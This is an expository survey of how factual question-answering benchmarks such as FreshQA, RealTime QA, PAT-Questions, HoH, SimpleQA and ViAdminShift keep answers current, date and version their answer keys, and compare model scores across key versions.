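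A biomedical expert poses a question without knowing whether anyone can answer it yet. The competing programs search the literature for papers and passages, and the expert marks the useful ones. Once these seem sufficient, the expert declares the question ready to answer, and from the next round the programs may also submit answers. The expert judges those too, and the programs receive the feedback before the following round. Each edition has four rounds, two weeks apart, with a newer collection of papers each time.

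An expert can close a question when the answer is complete and unlikely to change, or when the question is no longer of interest. Experts closed only about 12 percent of questions after the first satisfactory answer. The answer to "What are the available vaccines for COVID-19?", for example, changed radically while the task was running. For another question, about the complications of nasal swab tests, the programs found six in one edition and two more, fainting and cardiac arrest, in the next.

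Under the grading rules, experts judge a paper's relevance once, and programs get no further credit for finding it again. But a program can submit an answer in any round, even if an expert has already accepted an earlier one, because what counts as correct and complete may have changed. Each round has its own scores, so a new answer doesn't alter the old results.

The method takes a lot of expert time. Over the first three editions, 14 experts handled 256 questions, and each question stayed active for about four rounds. Experts also apply their own standards to the questions they pose. Krithara and colleagues say they don't offer Synergy as an objective measure of performance, so it is a poor choice for comparing models across years.

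The task is still running but revises few old answers. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition added 63 new questions and brought back 3 that had remained open from earlier years, so that experts could add newer evidence and revise the answers. The training data from earlier editions contains 400 questions. BioASQ's main task has 5,729 earlier questions and uses questions that already have widely accepted answers. Its experts can improve the reference material after each year's competition, but no questions stay open from year to year. Some of the accepted answers will presumably change too.

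### What a date adds

A date fully repairs an old answer about an office-holder, but it does less for a revised finding, as the table shows.

| Question | Old answer | Later answer | What the dated old answer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children? | Not enough information (2011) | Supported (2019) | What Cochrane's reviewers concluded in 2011 |
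| Do probiotics prevent the bowel disease in premature babies? | Supported (2014) | Not enough information (2023) | What Cochrane's reviewers concluded in 2014 |
| How many moons does Saturn have? | 82 (2019) | 285 (2026) | How many moons astronomers had recognized in 2019 |
| Did people make the COVID-19 virus? | Pants on Fire (2020) | Unsupported and in dispute (2021) | How PolitiFact rated the claim in 2020 |

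Because of the date, each row describes what a group of people believed rather than how the world was. If the antibiotics reduce infections now, they presumably did so in 2011, when the reviewers couldn't yet tell. "Not enough information" was a fair description of the evidence, but parents couldn't learn from it whether the drugs worked.

The later answers need dates as well. The 2014 review on probiotics reached a confident conclusion that was the latest at the time, but it lasted nine years at most. A key that labels the 2023 conclusion "correct" without a date would again treat a conclusion that may change as permanent.

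It also helps to name whose view the answer records. Adding "as of May 2021" to the question about the virus would not be enough, because PolitiFact had withdrawn its verdict by the end of that month and other fact-checkers may not have. The question "How many moons of Saturn had astronomers recognized by the end of 2019?" names both the group and the date, so its answer will always be 82.

Rewording a question in this way changes what it tests, however. The model must now match each answer to its year, and models are bad at this. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when a question named an older guideline, and they suggested that training may make models lose superseded knowledge. Vladika and colleagues attribute outdated answers to the opposite problem, that models retain old knowledge too well. Both explanations may be right, because a model can repeat an old conclusion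 when a question mentions no date and still be unable to give the expert view from 2011.

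## How do FreshQA, RealTime QA and self-updating datasets keep their answers current?

Adding a date keeps an old answer true, but someone who asks who runs a country usually wants the current leader's name. A few benchmarks therefore try to keep their answers current. People update the answers in FreshQA and RealTime QA, while the other benchmarks use programs that read a database, a website or successive copies of Wikipedia.

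| Benchmark | Questions | Where the current answer comes from | Planned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTime QA (2022) | About 30 new ones a week | News quizzes | New questions weekly; old answers stay as they are |
| FreshQA (2023) | 600 | People who look it up | Weekly |
| PAT-Questions (2024) | 6,172 | A stored database query for each question | Quarterly, or whenever a user reruns the queries |
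| DyKnow (2024) | Sentences with a gap to fill | The Wikidata database | At each test |
| HoH (2025) | 96,124 and growing | Successive copies of Wikipedia | Monthly |
| RT-QA (2026) | 320 | A program that reads a live website | At each test |

### FreshQA

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA. Researchers and freelancers wrote the questions and recorded, for each one, the year the answer last changed and a web page that supports the answer. Vu and colleagues reviewed every question by hand, added other acceptable forms of each answer, and set aside 500 questions for testing and 100 for later development work.

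The questions fall into four classes, which began with equal numbers:

- Never-changing: "What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II of England famous for keeping?"
- Slow-changing, where the answer typically changes over several years: "How many vehicle models does Tesla offer?"
- Fast-changing, where it typically changes within a year: "Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?" (The award is a German prize for board games.)
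- False-premise, where the model must point out a mistake in the question: "When did the UK adopt the Euro?"

A question can move between classes. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but it would become fast-changing if he married again. The question of how much longer Brittney Griner will spend in a Russian prison has had a false premise since Russia released her in 2022. The test set started with 125 questions per class, but the published scores are consistent with 126 never-changing questions and 124 false-premise ones, so one question had apparently already moved.

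The answer to a "never-changing" question should not change in the future, but it may have changed in the past. One example is whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. The answer changed from no to yes in 2023.

To keep the upkeep manageable, the researchers left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week, so a weekly check can catch nearly every change within days. They also gave each question a date for its next review. If the maintainers reviewed the 150 fast-changing questions monthly, the 150 slow-changing ones quarterly and the other 300 once a year, they would make about 52 checks a week instead of 600.

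### When "as of my knowledge cutoff" earns credit

FreshQA has two grading modes, both of which require a definite answer. Relaxed grading checks only that the main answer is right, while Strict grading requires every statement in the reply to be accurate and up to date. One reply correctly named Max Verstappen as the latest Formula 1 champion but added false details about his early career, so it passed under Relaxed and failed under Strict.

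Many replies in 2023 began with "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021". In Relaxed mode, this opening doesn't affect the score if the main answer is right. A reply with this opening earns credit in Strict mode only if the fact clearly can't have changed since that date. A model that used the phrase before naming Ali Daei as the first footballer to score 100 international goals got the point in both modes, because nobody can replace him as the first. A model that used it before saying the United Nations had 193 members got the point only in Relaxed mode.

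The second model was right, since the UN still had 193 members. It would also have passed under Strict if it had replied "193" without mentioning a date, even though its information would have been no better. Strict grading therefore rewards a model for leaving out a true and useful warning.

This probably affected the published scores. On slow-changing questions, GPT-4 got 4.0 percent under Strict (5 of 125 questions), while the older GPT-3.5 got 15.2 percent (19 questions). GPT-4's overall score fell from 46.4 percent under Relaxed to 28.6 percent under Strict. Vu and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to outdated answers, which often opened with the cutoff phrase, but some of those answers were presumably still right.

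Two of the researchers graded the same 100 replies and agreed on 99 under Relaxed grading and 96 under Strict. They also wrote FreshEval, a set of instructions for a judge model, whose grades matched theirs about 96 percent of the time. FreshEval needs a recent copy of the answer key.

The other 2023 results are mostly of historical interest because the models and many of the answers have since changed. On 26 April 2023, no model scored above 32.0 percent under Strict evaluation without search, and adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 28.6 to 75.6 percent.

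### FreshQA's upkeep since 2024

FreshQA's maintainers promise to update the answers "weekly or upon request" and ask users to report mistakes by email or in the spreadsheet. A May 2025 copy of the project's page on ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, lists 54 releases between 26 February 2024 and 6 May 2025, each in its own spreadsheet. A strict weekly schedule would have produced 63.

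The longest gap between releases lasted 47 days, from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. Donald Trump took office on 20 January, so any answer that depended on who was president would have been wrong for two weeks, even in the latest release.

In late 2024, the release dates announced on the FreshLLMs page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, were fairly reliable. A release announced in late October for 4 November appeared on time, and the next came two weeks later instead of one. In May 2025, the page listed another release for 13 May, but it is unclear whether that one appeared or whether the updates have continued.

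FreshQA's updates seem to depend on goodwill. On its page, Vu and colleagues thank five people for helping with updates, and the only sponsorship they mention is 10,000 free searches for people who use their search method. They also warned that answers could go out of date between updates, and hoped that volunteers would help.

### RealTime QA

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) avoided revising old answers by asking new questions. Every Saturday at 3 a.m. GMT, the team posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. A script extracted the questions under their supervision. The quiz writers had already chosen the correct options, so the team didn't have to research the answers.

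Participants could use any sources and had a week to submit a system's answers before the next set appeared. For each question, the organizers searched the three news sites and shared up to ten articles.

RealTime QA ran six systems of its own every week for comparison. Two answered from memory, two read passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and two read articles from the news search. The table shows their results on 1,470 questions from between June 2022 and June 2023. In the table, RAG refers to a smaller model trained to answer from passages, and the last column requires an exact match with the reference answer.

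| Model | Documents | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | None | 39.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT-3 | None | 44.9% | 15.3% |
| RAG | Wikipedia, 2018 | 27.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, 2018 | 43.9% | 13.3% |
| RAG | News search | 46.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-3 | News search | 66.5% | 34.6% |

The news search improved GPT-3's answers a lot, while old documents made them slightly worse than having none. In the first six weeks, GPT-3 with the news search gave a correct free-text answer 52 percent of the time. For 34 percent of questions, the search hadn't found the right information, and for 13 percent, it had but GPT-3 misread it. People with access to Google scored 96.7 percent on a sample of 300 multiple-choice questions.

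When the search failed, GPT-3 often gave an outdated answer. One question from 8 July 2022 asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. GPT-3 named Andrew Cuomo, who had resigned as governor of New York in 2021. The reference answer was Boris Johnson, but he was Britain's head of government, and the Queen was its head of state. The organizers had copied this mistake from the quiz that supplied the question.

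It is unclear whether RealTime QA is still running. Stanford AIMS's entry for it in a database of benchmark results lists 7,877 items with published responses. These cannot all be different questions, because at the first-year pace that many would take until 2027. If the entry counts each question two or three times, once for each form of the test, the weekly rounds continued until at least early 2024 and perhaps early 2025. The entry also marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means the best models score too high for the benchmark to tell them apart.

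### Revising answers or adding questions

FreshQA includes the same question about the Spiel des Jahres every year, and its maintainers must replace the answer after each award. RealTime QA instead ties its questions to a date. Its 24 June 2022 set included a question about which age group had begun to receive COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States "this week". The answer, children under five, will always be right for that week, but the question is unclear without the date.

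Kasai and colleagues measured how quickly this becomes a problem by delaying the news search by different amounts of time after a set of questions appeared. GPT-3's accuracy held steady or improved for about 24 hours, then fell substantially, presumably because the search was finding articles about later events while the question still said "this week". About one question in ten doesn't have this problem because it is about the past, such as the year Internet Explorer first appeared.

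RealTime QA allows a new system to be compared fairly on a past week's questions, provided it uses only information available while that week was open. This condition is hard to meet with a model whose training data covers the following years, and an old question mainly tests whether such a model remembers the news.

RealTime QA also needs a steady supply of new questions. *OKBench* (2025), which describes an automated alternative, notes that RealTime QA depends on outside quizzes and a weekly schedule. The organizers had already left out two other quizzes because of a paywall or difficulty extracting the questions. Coverage is also narrow because the questions are in English and favor American and British news. FreshQA's maintainers can choose any topic, but they have to keep checking the answers to the same questions.

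### PAT-Questions

*PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) uses a stored query, rather than a person, to look up each answer in Wikidata, the volunteer-edited database. Its questions all concern the present, such as "Which team does Cristiano Ronaldo play for currently?" or which team he played for before his current one.

Wikidata stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with start and end dates. For the Ronaldo question, the subject is Ronaldo, the relation is "member of sports team" and the object is the team. When he changes teams, only the object and the dates change, so the same query finds the new answer.

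The researchers wrote question templates for many such relations and filled them with names to produce 2,882 questions. Another 3,290 questions require two steps, such as one asking for the head coach of the team Ronaldo plays for. The researchers checked 1,000 answers by hand and dropped every question whose query returned no answer.

Running the queries takes almost no effort, and Meem and colleagues promised to do it every quarter. With quarterly updates, an answer that changes every six months would still be out of date for an average of a month and a half after each change, or a quarter of the time. A user can avoid this by running the queries on the day of the test.

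The paper provides answer keys for December 2021 and December 2023. Given documents from a January 2024 search, GPT-3.5 scored 15.5 percent on the single-step questions with the 2023 key and 14.8 percent with the 2021 key. Some answers were the same in both keys, and the model rarely found the ones that had changed. New Bing, which could search the web, answered only 9 of 50 two-step questions correctly. These are old systems, and current ones may do much better.

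### One query before and after a change of president

A query in Wikidata's language, SPARQL, can ask who heads the government of the United States:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  wd:Q30 p:P6 ?term .
  ?term ps:P6 ?person ; pq:P580 ?start .
}
ORDER BY DESC(?start) LIMIT 1
```

Q30 is Wikidata's code for the United States, P6 for "head of government" and P580 for the start date. The query collects every recorded term of office, sorts them by start date with the latest first, and returns the person at the top. Taking the second person instead answers the question about the previous officeholder. The table shows what would happen in January 2025.

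| Moment | Latest terms in Wikidata | Current head | Previous head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Biden from 2021, Trump from 2017 | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| 20 January, after the inauguration but before any edit | Biden from 2021, Trump from 2017 | Joe Biden (wrong) | Donald Trump (wrong) |
| After an editor adds the new term | Trump from 2025, Biden from 2021 | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |

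The query never changes, so nobody has to update the benchmark. But the query's answer is only as current as the last edit to the underlying data, and that edit has to be complete. If an editor records the end of Biden's term and forgets to add Trump's, this query still returns Biden. A query for the term without an end date would return nothing, which is a better failure because a maintainer can easily spot a missing answer.

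Queries about the past need similar care. Meem and colleagues say they kept facts with an end date no later than December 2021 for that month's key. Taken literally, this rule would miss anyone who was in office that month and left in 2022, and would return their predecessor instead. The wording may be loose, but anyone building a dated key this way should check a few such cases.

### When Wikidata is late or wrong

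Wikidata editors usually update a national leader's entry quickly, but updates for less famous people can take a long time. In Shrinivasan and Razniewski's sample of changes to footballers' entries, late additions outnumbered new events by about seven to one. *PAT-Questions* includes many less famous people, so even a freshly run query may return a player's former team.

Some entries are wrong. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) reports that Wikidata has about 1.5 billion statements and that a small portion of the data in such databases is erroneous. The two-step questions are more likely to have wrong answers because they depend on two facts. If each fact has an independent 95 percent chance of being current, the final answer has only about a 90 percent chance of being current.

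A question may also have several correct answers in the database, for example when two people share an office. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) describes a stricter procedure, in which the developers compare two dated copies of Wikidata, write questions about new or changed facts, and use a query to confirm that each question has exactly one answer. This guards against ambiguity, but a wrong Wikidata entry can still pass the check.

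Many older question sets relied on Freebase, a database that shut down in 2015. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing* (2023) reports that the answers to most of those questions have since changed. The paper adapts WebQuestionsSP, a popular set, to Wikidata, which required new queries as well as new answers.

### DyKnow

DyKnow, a 2024 benchmark, also relies on Wikidata but looks up the answer when someone runs the test. The model completes a sentence such as "The president of Italy is", and DyKnow classifies the answer as correct, outdated or incorrect. This is more informative than an ordinary score because it separates outdated knowledge, such as naming a previous president, from other errors.

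The three labels are hard to assign accurately. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that five graduate students checked 1,000 replies from eight models. They agreed with only 67 percent of the "correct" labels that DyKnow's method assigned. Agreement rose to 98 percent when the model also had to give the start date and the grader checked it.

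One likely reason is that a model can give the right name from old knowledge. A model trained in 2018 would now correctly name Donald Trump as president but give 2017 as the start date. Vu and colleagues describe the same problem with the Emmy for best drama. *Succession* was the latest winner when they wrote, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could have been right by luck. However, if the students treated a wrong start date as a mistake, the comparison was bound to favor the method that checks dates.

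### Programs that read live websites

Some answers change too fast for any database to stay current. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RT-QA, which covers topics such as yesterday's weather, share prices and tomorrow's concerts. It has 320 questions in Chinese (the paper's breakdowns add up to 322). Each question comes with a short program instead of a reference answer.

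The program works out which dates a phrase like "tomorrow" or "the past three days" refers to, then extracts the answer from an official website. The researchers run it at the same time as the model under test, so the answer key is only moments old.

A language model, Claude 4.5, wrote the programs. It returned a program in 71 percent of attempts, and 96.3 percent of those programs passed a manual check. People then made some questions harder, for example by replacing "Beijing" with a description of a conference held there. The harder version can use the same program because the answer is the same.

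Zhou and colleagues estimate that writing and maintaining one such program by hand takes about four hours. With the model's help, a person spends about three minutes, mostly on the final check, and the model uses about 160,000 tokens (word fragments). For 320 questions, that would reduce human time from 1,280 hours to 16. The estimate seems to leave out the time people spent making the questions harder.

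The programs stop working when websites change their layouts. About 5 percent needed repair during the main evaluation, which lasted six days in January 2026. If every program kept breaking at that rate, fewer than one in twenty would last a year without repair. The true share is probably higher, because some sites change their pages much more often than others. A second program, which also uses a language model, fixed every failure.

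But the repairs start only when a program crashes, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer, so some errors could go unnoticed. The paper's main example is the question of whether Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances tomorrow. If the program finds no matching dates on the page, it replies that there are none. A new page layout could produce the same reply even when concerts are scheduled, and because the reply would look valid, it wouldn't trigger a repair.

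The published outputs for this example contradict each other. The run on 31 October 2025 shows no performances on 1 November, but the run on 1 November lists three for "tomorrow", which it also dates 1 November. The second date is probably a mistake in the figure, since the program should have printed 2 November.

In the January tests, Doubao-Seed-1.8 did best of the eight models, averaging 46.5 percent, and GPT-5.2 scored 41.0 percent. The researchers attribute 45 percent of the mistakes to poor searching, such as relying on search summaries without opening the page. Another 20 percent involved dates. For example, one model used an October 2025 event to identify a city, then searched for exhibitions from that month instead of current ones. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

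### HoH

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *HoH* from the text of Wikipedia instead of a database. Each month they compare the latest copy of Wikipedia with the previous one to find the sentences that changed. A small language model separates changes of fact from changes of wording. A larger model then turns each factual change into a question with two answers, the old one and the new one, and further checks remove unclear or inaccurate items.

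This process had produced 96,124 questions by the November 2024 version. When a fact changes again, the program adds the newest answer and keeps the earlier ones with their dates. For the question of how many NBA teams the basketball player Russell Westbrook has played for, the record lists four, five and six as successive answers. Graders can use the earlier answers to tell an outdated answer from an invented one, as DyKnow does.

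The old text can also be used to test models. Ouyang and colleagues gave models a passage with the current answer and an outdated passage. The outdated passage lowered the accuracy of the mainstream models by at least 20 percent.

The small model that picks out factual changes was 96.8 percent accurate when tested against human labels. However, it detects only that a sentence now states a different fact, not whether the world has changed. If a Wikipedia editor corrects a wrong birth year, the program would store the wrong year as an "outdated" answer, as if it had once been correct.

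The dates are also approximate because they come from the monthly copies. The 1 August 2024 copy already listed Westbrook's total as six teams, up from five, after he joined the Denver Nuggets. He hadn't yet played for them, because the season starts in October.

The method can cover far more questions than FreshQA because no person has to look up the answers. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison table lists FreshQA as lacking maintenance, which seems unfair given that FreshQA has had 54 releases. For a few hundred important questions, weekly checks by people may well be more accurate than a monthly comparison of texts, but nobody has tested the two on the same questions.

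### Questions that no query can express

FreshQA's paper illustrates its question classes with eight examples. Only the questions about the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres and Brad Pitt's most recent film fit a simple Wikidata query. Another example asks how many models Tesla offers, which depends on what counts as a model. Another asks for the text of a tweet that Donald Trump never sent, which isn't in any database. News quiz questions such as "The IRS announced it will do what this week?" are also hard to express as simple database queries.

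Medical advice is harder still, because someone has to decide whether a new guideline version changes the answer for the patient in the question.

A program could help with some false-premise questions if its designers treated an empty result as an answer. For the question about Elon Musk's current spouse, a query should return nothing while he is unmarried. If it returned a name, the maintainers would know to reclassify the question. Meem and colleagues removed questions with empty results because Wikidata also returns nothing when a person is married but no editor has recorded the marriage.

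## What do dates and version numbers on an answer key achieve?

Replacing an outdated answer in a key can erase the answer that graders used for earlier models. FreshQA's separate releases avoid this, because anyone who knows which release a model was graded against can repeat the grading.

### A dated record

A complete record of a reference answer has five parts: the answer, the period when it is valid, the recording date, the source and its version, and the next review date. The table shows one for the question "What does the US Preventive Services Task Force recommend about daily low-dose aspirin for a 55-year-old at raised risk of heart disease but not of bleeding?" The recording and review dates are made up.

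| Field | Earlier entry | Later entry |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Start daily aspirin | Decide individually with a doctor |
| Valid period | April 2016 to April 2022 | From April 2022 |
| Date recorded | June 2019 | October 2022 |
| Source and version | Task Force statement on aspirin, 2016 | Task Force statement on aspirin, 2022 |
| Next review | None, because the period has ended | January 2027 |

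A grader first checks the test's as-of date. If the date is January 2020, the earlier entry applies and "start daily aspirin" is correct. If the date is October 2026, the later entry applies, and the grader can label the same reply outdated because it matches the earlier entry. A reply that matches neither entry is wrong. If the date is in 2010, neither entry applies and the grader should skip the question.

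The date recorded shows which answer was used to score a past test. In this example, the key was out of date from April to October 2022, so a test scored in July 2022 was scored against the 2016 answer. The valid periods alone would suggest the 2022 answer.

Database designers call these two kinds of date valid time and transaction time. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about hospital patients and stores both dates for each fact in a patient's record. The same design would suit an answer key.

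The source version also works as a tag for finding every answer that depends on the same statement.

### Storing the answers from before and after a reform

*ViAdminShift*, the benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, comes close to this kind of record. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. The benchmark's developers used official tables to generate 7,995 questions. For nearly every question whose answer changed, the key stores both the new answer and the old one. For example, for the question of which province the commune of Hòa Hiệp is in, it gives Ho Chi Minh City as the current answer and Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu as the old one.

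Seven small models that didn't know about the reform correctly answered 73 to 91 percent of the control questions, which covered unaffected wards. When both the ward and its province had changed, they answered at most 1 percent correctly, and 88 to 95 percent of their answers described the old map. Without the stored old answers, a score near zero could equally mean that the models knew nothing about these places.

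The current version of the answer key is named 2025-07-01, after the date it describes. Between April and September 2026, three provinces became centrally run cities and 22 rural communes became urban wards, all under their old names. Most of the questions ask only for names, so just four went out of date. The developers list the answers to those four as correct only at the version date. They plan to build later versions from newer official sources and leave the released ones unchanged.

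### Where to put the date

A test can give the date in the question, in the name of a source or in its general instructions, and the choice affects what the test measures.

| Place | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "As of 2016, what did American experts recommend about aspirin?" | Memory of the advice that year |
| A named source | "What did the Task Force's 2016 statement recommend?" | Memory of one document |
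| The instructions | "Today is 1 June 2016", once, before all the questions | Memory, and whether the model applies the date |

If a question includes a date or names a source, its answer can be graded indefinitely, but a model that can give only the current advice will fail the question.

Putting the date in the instructions takes the least work. A maintainer can move the whole test to another date by changing one line, provided the key has an answer for that date. However, models may ignore that line.

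*ViAdminShift* first tested whether 67 models knew about the reform by mentioning it in questions about 80 wards. Twenty models named the right new province at least half the time. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11 percent of their answers. Adding the month and year to the question raised that share to 100 percent for six of the 20. An undated test would have wrongly suggested that most of these 20 models did not know about the reform.

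The developers then tested where to put the date. When they put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, and turned off step-by-step reasoning, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of their answers. Moving the same sentence into the question lowered that share by 14 to 76 percentage points for six of the eight models tested both ways. With reasoning on, adding "as of" and a date to the question eliminated such answers for seven of eight models.

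These comparisons used 80 wards and a single run per condition, and the developers hadn't planned them in advance. Other subjects may give different results. Still, the effects are large. A benchmark that gives the date only in its instructions probably measures attention to the date as much as knowledge.

A date in the question can also cause mistakes. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 started to assign unaffected wards to neighboring provinces, and their accuracy on those wards fell by 18 to 21 points. The date seems to have led the models to answer as if something had changed. Without the control questions, the developers would have seen only the improvement.

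The models did better on the old provinces. When the question specified January 2025, before the reform, nine of 11 models gave only the old province in at least 88 percent of their answers. GPT-6-Luna and HY4 did so in about 45 percent. Accuracy on older medical guidelines fell sharply by comparison, but many of the Vietnam questions include the old province's name, so a model can copy the answer without recalling it.

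### Admitting only answers that should not change

Another approach is to leave out time-sensitive questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, did this for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, by requiring answers that would not change over time. For example, a question about a character's partner in the series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. They banned the tag "as of 2023" because it would make the questions contrived, and required every question to be answerable by the end of 2023.

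The rule against tags is mainly about style, since SimpleQA accepts dated questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) use a similar rule for FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions about facts in Wikipedia. They accept facts that never change and facts tied to a date in the question, such as who was president of the United States in 1995.

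Wei and colleagues at OpenAI enforced their rule against answers that could change in two stages. While people wrote the questions, ChatGPT flagged for revision any whose answers could change. A second person then answered each question independently and judged whether the answer would stay the same. The team dropped the question if this person thought the answer would change or gave a different answer from the original.

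As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the researchers examined the mismatches. They estimated that about 3 percent of the benchmark had errors, usually because of ambiguous wording, conflicting sources or questions with several right answers. For instance, an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce in two different years. This check came before the release, so it couldn't show whether the answers would stay correct.

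*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, though much of this was unrelated to wrong answers. It removed near-duplicates, such as most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and 809 questions whose source websites had opted out of some AI uses. It also balanced the topics and kept harder questions.

The researchers compared the original sources with the answers of several models that could search the web. This would probably reveal many answers that had changed since 2024, though no step checked specifically for them. At that stage the researchers removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12 percent) because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. That is four times OpenAI's estimated error rate. The estimate may have been too low, but the earlier steps had also favored questions that three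 leading models answered wrongly, which are more likely to be faulty.

Haas and colleagues also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. The answer key lists 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, for example, and the grader now accepts anything within 5 percent of that. Such a range allows for small revisions to an estimate, but it would not have covered the 24 percent drop in the UN's figure for Moldova's population.

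Some questions may still go out of date. One asks how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department, and the keyed answer is 7. The question doesn't specify a season, so a later episode could contradict that answer.

The rule against changing answers also excludes many questions people ask. By the earlier estimates, 15 to 18 percent of the Google searches in Natural Questions have answers that can change. A model could answer all of SimpleQA correctly and still name a former president as the current one or recommend a drug that doctors no longer use.

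SimpleQA's cutoff widens this gap every year. *Thomson* (August 2026), a paper about a new model, uses SimpleQA Verified as one of its tests of factual memory. Knowledge of events after 2023 can't directly improve the model's score on that test. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools get nearly everything right, so the benchmark is of little use for testing search either.

### Comparing scores from different versions

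Even a small change to an answer key can move a model's score. When Haas and colleagues replaced exact numbers with ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4, only because the grading of numbers had become more lenient. The score combines the model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the ones it attempted.

Changing the questions as well can reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 4 beats DeepSeek R1 on the original SimpleQA, 32.3 to 31.9, but loses on SimpleQA Verified, 28.3 to 33.3. Better reference answers may explain some of this, but the selection of questions probably explains more. Haas and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Only GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored significantly lower on the new version.

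Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same questions, key version and grader. The next table gives a made-up example of what can go wrong otherwise. A benchmark has 1,000 questions, and version 2 of the key changes 50 answers. Researchers tested model A in 2023 and model B in 2026.

| | Model A (2023) | Model B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 950 unchanged questions | 700 | 698 |
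| Old answers on the other 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Current answers on the other 50 | 2 | 40 |
| Score with version 1 | 740 | 703 |
| Score with version 2 | 702 | 738 |

If each team used the answer key that was current at the time, the published scores are 740 for A and 738 for B. A reader would conclude that nothing had changed in three years.

One remedy is to regrade A's stored replies with version 2, which shows that B gives 36 more answers that are correct today than A does. Regrading takes little effort because nobody has to rerun the old model, but it works only if someone kept the replies. Rerunning the model is a poor substitute because the company may have withdrawn it or changed it without renaming it. ViAdminShift publishes all the replies behind its results, partly for this reason.

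Regrading can't repair a multiple-choice question if the new answer isn't among the options, as may be true of many lung-cancer questions in MedGUIDE. It also judges model A on facts that emerged after its training, and whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the test.

A second remedy is to report the unchanged questions separately. On these questions the two models are almost equal, at 700 and 698, so B's advantage comes entirely from newer facts. This comparison is fair to both models, but it leaves out the questions on which they differ. The set of unchanged questions also shrinks with each new version and may include out-of-date answers that the maintainer hasn't noticed.

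The most useful remedy is to release the old and new keys together, as MedChangeQA and ViAdminShift do. Anyone with the replies can then calculate all the figures in the table. This adds little work for the maintainer, since the old key already exists.

An answer key with a version number can still contain errors. Stinard found eight questions in ClinicalBench whose keyed answers attribute a relative's disease to the patient. He left them in the released version 2 for transparency and plans to correct them in version 3. Until then, he excludes them from one of his main comparisons, which lowers the measured benefit of his system from 40.0 to 39.5 points. Leaving known errors in a released version is reasonable if the maintainer lists them, because silent corrections would create two keys with the same version number.

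### DeepFact: letting models challenge the key

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026; not the team that audited MedGUIDE) built a benchmark that lets anyone with better evidence overturn its answers. It tests programs that check facts in long research reports written by AI systems. Each of its 944 claims, drawn from 20 reports, has a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradictory", and a written reason for it.

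The researchers wanted a revisable key because experts turned out to be unreliable. They asked PhD students to check claims in reports from their own fields, and mixed in some claims whose correct verdict was already known. Most of these were real sentences with an error added. The experts judged only 60.8 percent of the known claims correctly. Someone who rejected every one of them would have scored over 80 percent, so the experts must have missed many of the planted errors.

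The procedure, which the researchers call Audit-then-Score, has four steps:

1. A fact-checking program, the challenger, gives a verdict on every claim.
2. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares that evidence with the reason in the key and accepts the new verdict if the evidence is stronger.
4. The accepted changes form a new key version, and the challenger's score comes from that version.

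The experts acted as auditors in three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 percent to 80.4, 85.3 and then 90.9 percent. The original labeling took 65.5 percent of the experts' time, while the third audit took less than 6 percent.

The published figures for the first audit are consistent with a total of 143 hidden claims. The program corrected the expert on 32 claims. On 23 others, the expert had been right and the program was wrong, but the expert accepted the program's answer on 4 of them (2.8 percent of the total). On another 16, both were wrong and the expert's verdict stayed wrong. This last group is the harder problem, because the program is unlikely to flag a mistake it shares with the key. An out-of-date answer could survive in the same way if the program relies on the same old papers as the key.

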